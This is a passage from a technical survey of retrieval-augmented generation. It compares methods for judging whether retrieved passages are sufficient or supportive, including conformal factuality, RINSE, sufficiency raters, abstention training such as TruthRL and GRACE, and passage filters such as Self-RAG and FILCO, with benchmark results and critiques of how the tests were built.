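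SURE-RAG was also better than averaging at choosing which questions to answer. When each system answered the 30% of questions it was most confident about, the risk of an unsupported answer was 0.1642 for uncalibrated SURE-RAG and 0.2588 for averaging. The advantage was small when they answered 50% of questions (0.3600 against 0.3783) and disappeared at 70% (0.5457 against 0.5350).

The result at 70% probably comes from the makeup of the test set. Only about a third of the examples seem to have had sufficient evidence, since 0.70 × (1 − 0.5350) is 0.33. A system that has to answer 70% of the questions would then have a risk of about 0.53 even if it ranked every supported answer first.

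The gain in Macro-F1 depends largely on the feature for the retriever's uncertainty. Without it, the uncalibrated version drops from 0.8951 to 0.8370, about the same as a version restricted to pooled scores (0.8383). Removing the features for disagreement, conflict or coverage makes almost no difference. The retrieval scores also came from how Qiu and colleagues built the benchmark. With ordinary keyword-search scores instead, Macro-F1 was 0.8347. This is probably a better guide to practice, and it is lower than the 0.8888 of a model that simply reads the question, the answer and all the passages together.

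SURE-RAG's classifier may be using average neutrality to count supporting passages rather than recognising a missing hop. HotpotQA questions usually need two passages, so a complete set of five contains two supporting passages and an incomplete set contains fewer. Average neutrality rises when a supporting passage is missing. Counting this way would fail on questions that need one passage or three.

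SURE-RAG did poorly on more natural errors. On HaluBench, a collection of answers to questions from several fields, including finance and medicine, its F1 for detecting bad answers was 0.3343, compared with 0.4863 for the best simple pooling method and 0.7389 for GPT-4o. SURE-RAG beat GPT-4o on the HotpotQA examples, with a Macro-F1 of 0.8951 against 0.7284, but it had trained on examples of that kind.

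Liu, Chen and colleagues found a similar failure on HaluBench with a classifier that combines word-overlap features. Its AUROC was 0.879 when the training and test data came from the same sources, but averaged 0.466, worse than guessing, on sources left out of training. Training on 100 labelled examples from the new source raised the average to 0.675. Operators who train a method for combining scores should therefore test it on their own documents before using it.

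### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

A system can delete claims that score below a threshold and keep the rest of the answer. *Conformal factuality* is a method for choosing that threshold, and it comes with a guarantee. The procedure, described in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), starts with calibration questions whose answers contain claims already labelled true or false.

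For each calibration answer, the program finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim, which is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. With n calibration questions and an accepted error rate α, it sorts the n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are nine questions, with thresholds of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.70. For a new question, the system deletes all claims that score 0.70 or less and joins the others into a new answer. The guarantee is that with a probability of at least 80%, every remaining claim is true.

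A stricter guarantee needs more data and removes more claims. At α = 0.1, the threshold in this example rises to 0.90. At α = 0.05, the position is 10, but there are only nine thresholds, so the system would have to delete every claim. It would need at least 19 calibration questions to avoid this.

The guarantee doesn't require an accurate scorer. If the scorer can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the threshold rises until it removes most of both. An answer with no claims left counts as factual because it contains nothing false.

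In March 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the method on biographies, maths problems and search questions. They supplied sufficient reference text for each question to rule out retrieval errors. They measured how many answers had no false claims, how many still had any claims, and how many still contained enough to answer the question. When they demanded high factuality, the method kept few of the true claims and left many answers empty or uninformative. The method also can't add facts that the model left out, because it only deletes claims.

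Larger scoring models were not reliably better. A small NLI model that compared each claim with the whole reference text matched or outperformed language models that rated the claims. Chen and colleagues report that the language models needed over 100 times as much computation, though their own estimates imply about 29 times as much for a single call to gpt-oss-20b.

The guarantee also depends on the calibration questions and the new ones being similar, an assumption that statisticians call *exchangeability*. Chen and colleagues broke this assumption in two ways. The first was to calibrate the method on claims from GPT-4 and apply it to answers from smaller models. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the promised level, most clearly on the maths problems. Some NLI-based scorers still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims.

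They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones written by a language model. Factuality fell sharply below the target, and fell further as the share of false claims rose. Adding false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee, provided their share was at least as high as in the test answers. But an operator rarely knows that share in advance, and the added claims raised the threshold, which left many more answers empty.

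## Judging before an answer is written whether the documents suffice

A system can also judge whether the context is sufficient before the generator writes anything, from the question and the passages alone.

Checking the documents first can save money, because the system doesn't generate answers it would then discard. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues, who devised the *Parasite* example, presented a scorer called RINSE that takes a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one GPU. The 12 models in their abstention test took 92 to 855 milliseconds to write answers of at most 24 tokens.

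Checking the documents before an answer is written also prevents a fluent wrong answer from skewing the check. Chen and colleagues tested this on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, so models can't have learned the answers in training. They paired sufficient and insufficient sets of articles and measured *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which a method gives the sufficient set the higher score. Ties count as half, so guessing gets 0.5. Four methods that read a generated answer, for example by asking the model whether the answer is true, scored between 0.503 and 0.520, while RINSE, which doesn't read one, scored 0.773.

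The comparison favours RINSE somewhat. All four methods used answers from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the entailment method compared the answer with each article separately, so it could not combine facts across articles.

### A language model as the rater

Joren and colleagues prompt their rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to list the questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, and to answer each one. The rater then outputs 1 if the context is sufficient or 0 if it is insufficient. The prompt includes one worked example, about when the publisher of Roald Dahl's booklet on railway safety ceased to exist. The context is sufficient because the text names the publisher as the British Railways Board and gives the board's dates as 1963 to 2001.

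They compared this rater with four alternatives on their 115 hand-labelled cases, using precision and recall to measure how well each method found the sufficient texts.

| Method | Needs the true answer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one worked example | No | 93.0% | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Gemini, instructions only | No | 87.0% | 0.885 | 0.871 |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter rater | No | 87.8% | 0.853 | 0.935 |
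| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 0.938 | 0.726 |
| Search for the answer string | Yes | 80.9% | 0.870 | 0.758 |

The entailment model rarely called a text sufficient when it wasn't, but it missed more than a quarter of the sufficient texts, even though it was given the true answer. One reason is that sufficient text doesn't always entail the reference answer. The model also scored the text in pieces and kept the highest score, so it could miss an answer that depended on two pieces.

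The sample is small. Gemini made 8 errors with the worked example in its prompt and 15 without it, so including the example mattered about as much as the choice between Gemini and FLAMe.

Gemini also uses a lot of compute as a rater, since it writes out its reasoning before each label and may produce more text than the answer would need. For use in a working system, Joren and colleagues switched to the smaller FLAMe. FLAMe can't read long texts, so they split the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the context as sufficient if any one chunk was. This method may therefore label the context insufficient when the two facts needed for a multi-hop question are in different chunks.

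### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Models answer many questions correctly despite insufficient context, so Joren and colleagues use both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence in its own answer to decide when the system should abstain.

To measure an open model's confidence, they sample 20 answers and then ask the model five times whether its answer is correct. This would cost too much with commercial models, so they ask those once for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

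A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the answer is wrong:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b × confidence + c × sufficient

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the program learns a, b and c from questions with known answers. The system answers if P(wrong) is below a threshold, which the operator can lower to reduce risk or raise to increase coverage. With invented values of a = 2, b = −3 and c = −1.5, and a threshold of 0.35, three questions might come out as follows:

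| Confidence | Context | P(wrong) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Sufficient | 0.17 | Answer |
| 0.70 | Insufficient | 0.48 | Abstain |
| 0.95 | Insufficient | 0.30 | Answer |

Joren and colleagues compared a threshold on confidence alone with a method that also used a label for whether the documents sufficed. When the models answered the same share of questions, adding the label raised the share of answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain was largest for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most confident about. For Gemini on the same benchmark, the gain exceeded 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions.

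Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue, and the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Joren and colleagues point out that Gemma got only 18.4% of these questions right, so low confidence already predicted most of the errors. FLAMe's chunks may also have contributed, because the facts for a MuSiQue question can be spread over as many as four of them.

The gain is in correct answers, which may not be supported by the passages. In the third row of the table, the system answers even though the passages don't contain enough information, and a correct answer still counts as a success. The method also doesn't reduce the number of answers the model has to generate, because the model must produce each answer before it can rate its confidence in it.

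### How RINSE scores a set of passages

RINSE uses only small models and produces a graded score instead of a yes-or-no label. It adds the results of three components, which Chen and colleagues call readers. Each is meant to detect one of the three ways they found evidence can fall short.

The *content reader* checks whether the passages cover every part of the question. It splits the question into overlapping windows of four word pieces and finds the best match for each window among the passages. It judges matches using a small reranker and word overlap, with rare words counting for more. For the *Parasite* question, the director passage matches the window with the film's name. If the award passage has replaced the birth-year passage, no passage closely matches the window with "born", and the score drops.

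The *span reader* is a question-answering model with 125 million parameters that picks out the stretch of text most likely to be the answer, or chooses "no answer". A passage's score is the margin by which its best stretch beats "no answer", and the set of passages gets the highest score of any passage in it. That score can be high even when the set is missing a hop, so the other readers have to catch those cases.

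The *cross-passage reader* handles facts spread across several passages. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model processes the question and up to five passages together, without generating any text. RINSE then measures how far the model's internal values at the last token lie along a particular direction. Chen and colleagues found this direction in other datasets by subtracting the average values for insufficient sets of passages from the average values for sufficient sets.

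The raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages, since a larger set has more chances of a good match. RINSE corrects for this before adding them:

s(q, E) = Σ [h(q, E) − c(|E|) − μ] / σ

The sum runs over the three readers. For each one, h is the raw score, c(|E|) is the typical score for a set with that many passages, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores in the training data. Suppose the span reader gives a raw score of 5, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. If sets of that size typically score 3, the reader adds 2 to the sum. If the set is much larger and sets of its size typically score 6, the same raw score subtracts 1 from the sum.

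The three readers have equal weights because none is best on every dataset. On NeoQA, the content reader alone scored 0.799, better than the full sum, while the span reader scored 0.508. NeoQA's news articles still contain plausible answers after the needed fact is gone, so looking for text that resembles an answer doesn't help. On IIRC, a set of questions about incomplete Wikipedia passages, the span reader scored highest of the three, at 0.904.

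### Pairwise accuracy and the problem of ties

Chen and colleagues compared RINSE with ten earlier methods on six datasets. They also gave Joren and colleagues' rating prompt to a frontier model, GPT-6 Luna.

| Dataset | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 |
| IIRC | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| NeoQA | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| HotpotQA | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
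| MuSiQue | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 |
| Average | 0.837 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

Self-RAG had the highest average of the earlier methods, but it wasn't designed for this task. It trains a generator to grade its own evidence as it writes. Chen and colleagues used only the part that grades each passage for relevance, and kept the highest grade.

Ties help explain GPT-6 Luna's lower average. Because Luna answers only yes or no, it gave both sets the same label in 26–57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and each tie counts as half. A dataset with 57% ties can't score above 0.43 + 0.57/2, or 0.715. NeoQA is the only dataset where Luna scored lower than that, so the 57% must come from there. Luna was right on about 91% of the NeoQA pairs it did separate ((0.676 − 0.285) / 0.43).

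Counting ties as half is reasonable, and for a yes-or-no label it makes pairwise accuracy equal to balanced accuracy over the same pairs. But RINSE is scored on its whole ranking, while an operator has to choose a cut-off, and RINSE's balanced accuracy at any single cut-off would normally be below 0.837. A graded score from Luna might have narrowed or closed the gap.

### How a test can leak the label

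Researchers usually make insufficient examples by altering sufficient ones, and the alteration can leave detectable signs. A scorer that detects those signs does well without judging whether the documents suffice.

In SQuAD 2.0, the choice of insufficient examples greatly affects how well simple word matching can judge whether a paragraph answers a question. The dataset pairs Wikipedia paragraphs with questions they answer. A program that counts how many of a question's words occur in the paragraph scores 0.993 when the insufficient examples pair paragraphs with unrelated questions. The same program scores 0.573 when the examples use the dataset's unanswerable questions, which annotators wrote about each paragraph as near misses that use its vocabulary.

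Chen and colleagues looked for similar clues in their own test. On IIRC, counting the passages was enough to score 0.891. For HotpotQA, they had replaced a supporting passage with one from another question. This kept the number of passages the same, but the replacements matched the question poorly. The typical replacement covered 4.6% of the question's words, weighted by rarity, compared with 44.8% for the passage it replaced. A program that used only the worst-matching passage in each set scored 0.941, well above RINSE.

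These clues matter for RINSE because its content reader uses word overlap. When Chen and colleagues kept only the IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE fell from 0.926 to 0.773, about the same as GPT-6 Luna's 0.774. On HotpotQA pairs matched for word coverage, RINSE fell from 0.853 to 0.776 but stayed above Luna's 0.709. RINSE had its lowest score on the near misses of SQuAD 2.0, where both Luna and Self-RAG beat it.

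A further test avoids artificial alterations and is closer to what a working system faces. For each question, Chen and colleagues ran a keyword search and a semantic search, took the top five passages from each, and kept the 3,149 cases in which only one search had found all the supporting passages. RINSE scored 0.813, Luna 0.800 and Self-RAG 0.674. RINSE's lead over the frontier model is small here, but it uses models small enough to run locally.

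### RINSE as a gate

Chen and colleagues also used RINSE to screen questions for the 12 models from their abstention test, so that a model received a question only if the score passed a threshold. They used the same 600 questions, half of which had sufficient evidence.

| | Without RINSE | With RINSE |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, insufficient evidence | 63.6% | 51.1% |
| Answered, sufficient evidence | 86.1% | 78.3% |

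The gate stopped about one in five of the answers that lacked sufficient evidence and one in eleven of those that had it, which is only slightly better than chance. Because half the questions had sufficient evidence and half did not, coverage fell from about 75% to 65%, while the share of answers given on insufficient evidence fell only from 42.5% to 39.5%.

This is a weak result for a scorer with a pairwise accuracy of 0.837. One likely reason is that pairwise accuracy compares only closely matched examples, such as two sets of passages for one question. A gate needs a single threshold for all questions, and a score that is high for one question may be low for another. Chen and colleagues report only one threshold. A stricter one might have stopped more unsupported answers, but also more good ones.

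The gate also saved 13.3% of generation time, but the check itself took a median of 36.5 milliseconds. The gate therefore saves time overall only when an answer takes more than about 275 milliseconds to generate, as it did for six of the 12 models. It would save much more time if answers were longer.

### Searching again

A system can also use the judgement to decide what to search for next, instead of abstaining. In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether the evidence so far is sufficient to answer the question, and to name what is missing. The system adds this to the question and searches again. Another model copies the useful sentences word for word into the evidence, and the loop repeats for up to four searches.

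One question asks for the name of a person Fredric Rieders testified against, who killed as many as 60 patients and is serving three life terms in Florence, Colorado. The judge first marked this person's identity as missing, and the search found Michael Swango. The judge then marked Swango's sentence as missing, and the next search returned the three life terms and the prison in Florence. The judge then rated the evidence sufficient, and the generator answered correctly.

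With Llama 3 8B as the generator, the loop's answers exactly matched the reference on 43.3% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 32.7% for SIM-RAG, a similar loop whose critic reads a provisional answer. Removing the judge from the first loop lowered its score to 27.5%, but this also removed the targeted queries, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from judging sufficiency. The loop took 1.61 seconds per question on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for a single search.

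The judge wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in only 6.44% of cases, but wrongly declared it insufficient in 31.60%. Some of those "insufficient" verdicts may have been correct. Li and colleagues counted the evidence as sufficient if the searches had found every supporting article, but the judge saw only the sentences copied from those articles, which may not have included the one it needed.

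The system answers even if the judge still finds the evidence insufficient after the last search. In one example, it had to name the national historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York. None of its four searches found the article on Valhalla Highlands, the reference answer. The judge called the evidence insufficient every time, but the generator still answered Cold Spring, another district. Li and colleagues measure only how well the answers match the reference, so their results don't show how often this happens or how many answers lack support.

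*MARA* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for documents with charts and tables that can abstain. The generator reads down the ranked results a few at a time, labels the evidence sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and keeps whatever is useful. It abstains if it reaches the end without keeping anything. If it has partial evidence, it still answers. Average accuracy across six benchmarks was 63.0%, compared with 58.3% when the same system always read the top three results.

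### Training the generator to abstain

A developer can also train the generator to abstain when the retrieved passages are insufficient. Chen and colleagues object that this training teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge rather than how to judge the passages. If training rewards correct answers and discourages wrong ones, the model learns to answer when it already knows the answer and abstain otherwise, whatever the passages contain.

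The objection applies quite well to *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *TruthRL* uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates several responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A correct answer gets +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering gets p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer whenever p is above one half. The reward does not depend on where the answer came from.

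Training cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on CRAG, a benchmark for RAG systems, from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model abstained on the remaining questions, about 8% before training and 24% after. Training also cut wrong answers when the model had no documents, from 44.5% to 16.3%. Wei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model better recognizing its "knowledge boundary".

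The passages still have some influence under this reward, because a passage containing the answer raises p. But a model that answers correctly from memory gets the full +1 even when the passages are useless. The training can therefore reduce wrong answers without reducing unsupported ones.

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) instead bases the label on the retrieved documents. A question counts as answerable only if some of them entail at least one claim in the reference answer. The paper's method, Trust-Align, trains a model on 19,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For an unanswerable question, the preferred response is a refusal, even if the model knows the answer. To make these questions hard to spot, the researchers chose documents for them that resemble supporting ones.

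The objection about memory doesn't apply to these labels, but the rule for assigning them is lenient, because a question counts as answerable if the documents support just one of several claims. Compared with an earlier training method, Trust-Align raised Llama 3 8B's score for refusing and answering the right questions by 24 to 48 points on three benchmarks. The correctness of answers improved for all nine models on one benchmark, but for only two of the nine on another. Song and colleagues attribute this mixed result partly to the measure, since untrained models can score points on it by answering from memory.

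Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, reply to the objection most directly. Their model has to choose between two formats. In one it quotes its evidence and then answers, and in the other it declares the evidence insufficient and may offer an answer from memory. The reward builds up in stages:

- 0.5 for following either format
- 1 more for choosing the right one, given whether the supporting passages are present
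- a further amount, only when the evidence is sufficient, for quoting the right sentences and answering correctly

The model gets no credit for an answer from memory. To avoid leaking clues about whether the documents sufficed, Zhao and colleagues also collected passages with several retrievers and kept the total number fixed when they inserted or removed supporting passages. However, swapping a passage can still leave a clue in the wording, as Chen and colleagues found with HotpotQA.

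They compared versions of the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows the share of answerable questions each version answered correctly, and the share of unanswerable questions for which it declined to answer or warned that the evidence was insufficient. QASPER consists of questions about research papers. ARENA is a reinforcement-learning method whose reward does not account for missing evidence.

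| Training | QASPER, correct | QASPER, declined or warned | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, declined or warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

ARENA made the model worse at noticing missing evidence, which is consistent with the objection to training that rewards only answers. Trust-Align made it refuse far too often, but its developers designed it for long answers with citations, which this test did not require. GRACE had the best balance, but on HotpotQA it improved on the untrained model by only about five points. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of that difference may be chance. A warning from GRACE is also weaker than an abstention, because the user may still see an unsupported answer below it.

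Basing training labels on whether the context is sufficient doesn't guarantee fewer wrong answers either. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, after changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. The model's abstention rate fell from 9.2% to 2.0%, and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. The training data was probably inconsistent. About 56% of questions in that part of HotpotQA have insufficient context, so some 700 others would still have trained the model to answer without enough evidence. Joren and colleagues also kept the version of the model with the most correct answers, which favours answering over abstaining.

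The objection about memory doesn't apply to GRACE, but Chen and colleagues raise others that apply to any trained generator. Developers have to repeat the training for each new model, and later training for other purposes can undo it. Customers of a closed model usually can't change its training objective. GRACE also needs training questions for which someone has marked the supporting sentences. Chen and colleagues suggest that a separate sufficiency scorer could supply that signal during training, but RINSE's modest results as a gate suggest that the signal would contain many errors.

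## Filtering passages for support before the model sees them

A support filter removes some of the retrieved passages before the generator reads the rest, whereas a sufficiency check gives one verdict on all of them together. Support relates passages to an answer, but the system has no answer at this stage. Some filters therefore use a draft answer. Others grade each passage against the question, measure how a passage changes the generator's output, or aim to keep a fixed share of the relevant text.

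### Testing a draft answer

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, have the model answer twice, once with the retrieved text and once without. An NLI model then estimates whether the retrieved text (the premise) entails the question with its draft answer (the hypothesis). If the probability of entailment is at least 0.5, the system returns the answer written with the retrieved text. Otherwise it *backs off* to the answer the model gave from memory.

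One of their questions asks who plays Jason on the American soap opera *General Hospital*. The search returned a page about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a different character, Cooper Barrett. Llama-2-13B answered correctly (Steve Burton) without the page and wrongly with it. The page doesn't establish who plays Jason, so the NLI model should reject it, and the system should return "Steve Burton".

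Yoran and colleagues tested the method on five question sets, using the top Google result from Wikipedia. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the answers match the reference, although the scoring rule differs between sets.

| Questions | No retrieval | Top result | Top result, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real Google queries) | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 |
| 2WikiMQA (multi-hop) | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 |
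| Bamboogle (multi-hop) | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 |
| StrategyQA (unstated reasoning steps) | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| Fermi (rough estimates) | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 |

With the filter (last column), retrieval never lowered a score. But the filter removed two-thirds of the gain from retrieval on 2WikiMQA. On multi-hop questions, the model writes a series of smaller questions and answers, and each must pass the NLI model's check. If any one fails, the filter discards all the retrieved text.

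On StrategyQA, the filter worked mainly by bypassing retrieval. The probability of entailment was below one-third for 96.2% of questions, so the system nearly always returned the answer the model gave without retrieved passages.

The filter also doesn't protect the model in every setting. Yoran and colleagues tested the larger Llama-2-70B on Natural Questions. It scored 38.4 without retrieval and between 34.2 and 36.2 with filtered low-ranked search results, depending on the prompt. With one prompt, it scored 38.8 with the unfiltered results, and adding the filter lowered the score to 36.2.

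The filter loses so much because entailment was a poor guide to which passages would help. On Natural Questions, the top result raised accuracy by 11 percentage points whether the probability of entailment was high or low. Yoran and colleagues read 25 cases per dataset in which the probability was low but retrieval had led to the right answer. In about half, the NLI model was wrong and the text did entail the answer. In at least a third of the others, the text didn't directly entail the answer, and the answering model had probably combined the text with information from its training.

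Rejecting the second group is a mistake only if the aim is correct answers. If the aim is support, the filter ought to reject those answers because they go beyond the passages. But backing off to the model's memory is then a strange next step, since an answer from memory has no passage behind it. An operator who has promised users sourced answers would do better to abstain or search again when the test fails.

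### Training the generator to ignore bad passages

Yoran and colleagues also tried to make the filter unnecessary. They trained a separate Llama-2-13B model on each of three question sets, using 1,000 examples from Natural Questions and about 500 questions each from 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA. At each step the passage was the top search result, a low-ranked one or one fetched for a different question, with equal probability. The target was always the correct answer. Training took at most three and a half hours on one GPU.

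With the top search result, the trained models scored 45.7 on Natural Questions, 66.9 on 2WikiMQA and 70.1 on StrategyQA, well above the filtered scores. Training without any passages had already raised the no-retrieval score on 2WikiMQA from 32.0 to 42.2, so some of this gain came from practice with the type of question. A fairer comparison is how much retrieval added, which on 2WikiMQA was 24.7 points for the trained model and 7.9 for the untrained model with the filter.

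Training on the mixture of passages mattered most when retrieval was bad. Models trained only on top results did about as well as the mixture-trained models when given top results, but scored 2 to 4 points lower when given random passages. With random passages, the mixture-trained models did about as well as models that had trained and answered without any passages.

However, like *TruthRL*, the training rewards correct answers from memory, so it may not reduce answers that the documents don't support. Yoran and colleagues saw a related risk, that the model would learn to make up answers it didn't know. For the single-hop questions, they kept only those that a much larger model could answer without retrieval, though they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the smaller model knows the answers too.

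### How a wrong draft selects its own evidence

Filtering passages against a draft answer can be circular. Suppose a user asks where a company has its headquarters, and the search returns an old annual report that places it in Zurich and a press release about its move to Basel. The model drafts "Zurich" from memory. A filter that keeps only passages that entail the draft will keep the annual report and drop the press release. The model then reads the annual report, answers "Zurich" and cites it. A check of the finished answer would find full support, because the filter has removed the document that contradicts it.

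Back-off has a milder version of this problem. The draft answer may come from the same text used to test it, though back-off doesn't choose among passages. Yoran and colleagues looked at questions that Llama-2-13B answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of these cases when the passages were low-ranked, and in 37% when they were random.

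The NLI model therefore often has to reject an answer whose words appear in the premise. It can still reject the answer if the passage uses those words for something else, as with Jason Gerhardt. But if the passage makes a false statement that answers the question, entailment is the correct label and the wrong answer passes the filter.

A system can avoid the circularity by testing passages against the question alone, or by drafting several different answers and looking for evidence for each. With the second method, it would at least check whether the press release supports "Basel".

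### Grading each passage

Self-RAG, from 2023, was one of two early systems that made grading retrieved passages a standard part of RAG. Its generator learns to write special markers in its output that grade whether a passage is relevant to the question, and whether it fully, partly or not at all supports what the model has just written from it. The system drafts a continuation from each passage separately and uses the grades to choose among the continuations. Self-RAG does test for support, but only after the model has read the passage, and it needs a specially trained generator.

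Corrective RAG (2024) filters documents with a small separate model and leaves the generator unchanged. (Its usual abbreviation, CRAG, is also the name of an unrelated benchmark.) The small model scores each document against the question. If at least one document scores high, the system splits the documents into short strips and drops the strips that score low. If all the documents score low, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it filters the strips and also searches the web. The score measures relevance, so a document on the right subject can pass even if it lacks the answer.

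It is hard to say how much Self-RAG's grades contribute to its answers. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) compared the released Self-RAG model with an ordinary pipeline that searches once. A language model judged Self-RAG's answers correct more often on 2WikiMultiHopQA (46.6% against 36.9%) and slightly less often on TriviaQA (77.4% against 79.5%). But Self-RAG ran on its own 7-billion-parameter model and the ordinary pipeline ran on the newer Llama 3 8B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grading.

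MAIN-RAG, a later method that needs no training, comes closer to testing each passage for support. One copy of a language model drafts an answer from each passage separately. A second copy reads the passage, the question and the draft, and judges whether the passage has specific information for answering the question and whether the draft is based on it. The score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so it is positive when "yes" is more probable. The system keeps passages that score at or above the average for that question, though developers can shift this threshold.

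Separate drafts reduce the circularity because one wrong draft no longer determines which passages are kept. A misleading passage can still lead the model to write a misleading draft that agrees with it.

The moving threshold has a different weakness. Because it is set at the average score, some passage always passes, so the filter alone can never signal that the system should abstain. Suppose four passages score 4, 2, −1 and −5. The average is 0, and the filter correctly keeps the first two. If the scores for another question are −2, −3, −6 and −9, the average is −5, and the filter again keeps the first two, although the judge leaned towards no on all four.

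FAIR-RAG also uses a language model to filter passages, but it filters for topical relevance. The model is prompted to remove only documents about a different entity or an unrelated topic, and to keep any document when in doubt. For a question about Terry Richardson's age, it should drop a page about Tony Richardson but keep one about Terry Richardson that lacks his date of birth. The page it keeps could be a distractor.

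Being this lenient makes sense because a strict grader would drop passages that hold only one part of a multi-hop answer, and FAIR-RAG has a later step that compares all the collected evidence with a list of the facts the question requires. But even the lenient rule could remove a passage the answer needs, because the prompt counts a document as irrelevant if it has no information about any entity named in the question. For "When was *Parasite*'s director born?", a literal reading of the prompt would remove the passage with Bong Joon-ho's birth year, since the question names only the film.

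Another language model assessed the filter's choices, and the filter's F1 ranged from 55.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 76.1% on TriviaQA. Aghajani Asl and colleagues attribute the low scores to the filter sometimes removing useful text, even though its prompt urges caution. Yet when they traced 200 wrong answers to their causes, they attributed only 1.5% to the filter, compared with 32.5% to retrieval and 31.0% to a generator that had the right evidence. They did not run the system without the filter, so its effect on the answers is unknown.

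### Measuring what a passage does to the generator

A third approach is to keep the text that helps the generator. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present FILCO, which selects sentences. To produce training data, they used the known answers and picked the best sentence from the retrieved text by one of three measures:

- **String inclusion:** the sentence contains the answer.
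- **Word overlap:** the sentence shares enough words with the answer or, when the task is to check a claim, with the claim.
- **Change in probability:** the sentence makes the generator more likely to produce the answer.

The third measure compares the probability of the correct answer o with and without the sentence t, given the question q:

P(o | t, q) / P(o | q)

If the generator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without the sentence and 0.6 with it, the ratio is 3. A ratio below 1 means the sentence makes the correct answer less likely.

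A live system has no correct answer to compare with, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to pick the sentence from the question and passages alone. This avoids the circularity of filtering with a draft answer, but the filter can only be as good as the measure used to create its training data, and none of the three measures tests for support. A sentence can contain the answer by accident. It can also make an answer likelier without establishing it, as a sentence saying that a director started university in 1988 does for a birth year of 1969. Word overlap can be circular too. Wang and colleagues point out that when the system is checking a false claim, the sentences that share the most words with it may repeat the error.

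FILCO was tested on six tasks with two models, FLAN-T5 and Llama 2. In the main experiments, it filtered only the top passage. Compared with using the whole passage, filtering improved every result and shortened the prompts by 44–64%. The gains were largest on Natural Questions (4.3 and 8.6 points for the two models) and on checking claims (6.2 and 4.3 points).

On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, the gain was only 1.0 to 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues think this is because the task is harder. The design probably contributes too, because the training data had a single best sentence for each question, and most HotpotQA questions need facts from two articles. The filter also had little to select from, because the top retrieved passage came from one of the supporting articles for only 16.7% of these questions.

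*Information gain pruning* needs neither training nor known answers. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, measure how uncertain the generator is about each word it writes, and keep a passage only if it makes the generator more certain. At each step t, the program takes the K most likely next tokens and calculates their entropy H, which is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all K are equally likely. It then averages over the T tokens of the answer:

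U(q) = (1/T) Σ H(t) / log K

Dividing by log K puts the result between 0 and 1. The information gain of a passage d is the drop in uncertainty when the prompt includes it:

IG(d, q) = U(q) − U(q | d)

The best threshold in their tests was about 0.05. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on five question sets with up to five Wikipedia passages from a keyword search. Pruning raised average F1 from 0.288 to 0.322 and cut the prompt from 837 tokens to 203. When they only reordered the passages by information gain, F1 stayed at 0.288, so the whole improvement came from removing passages.

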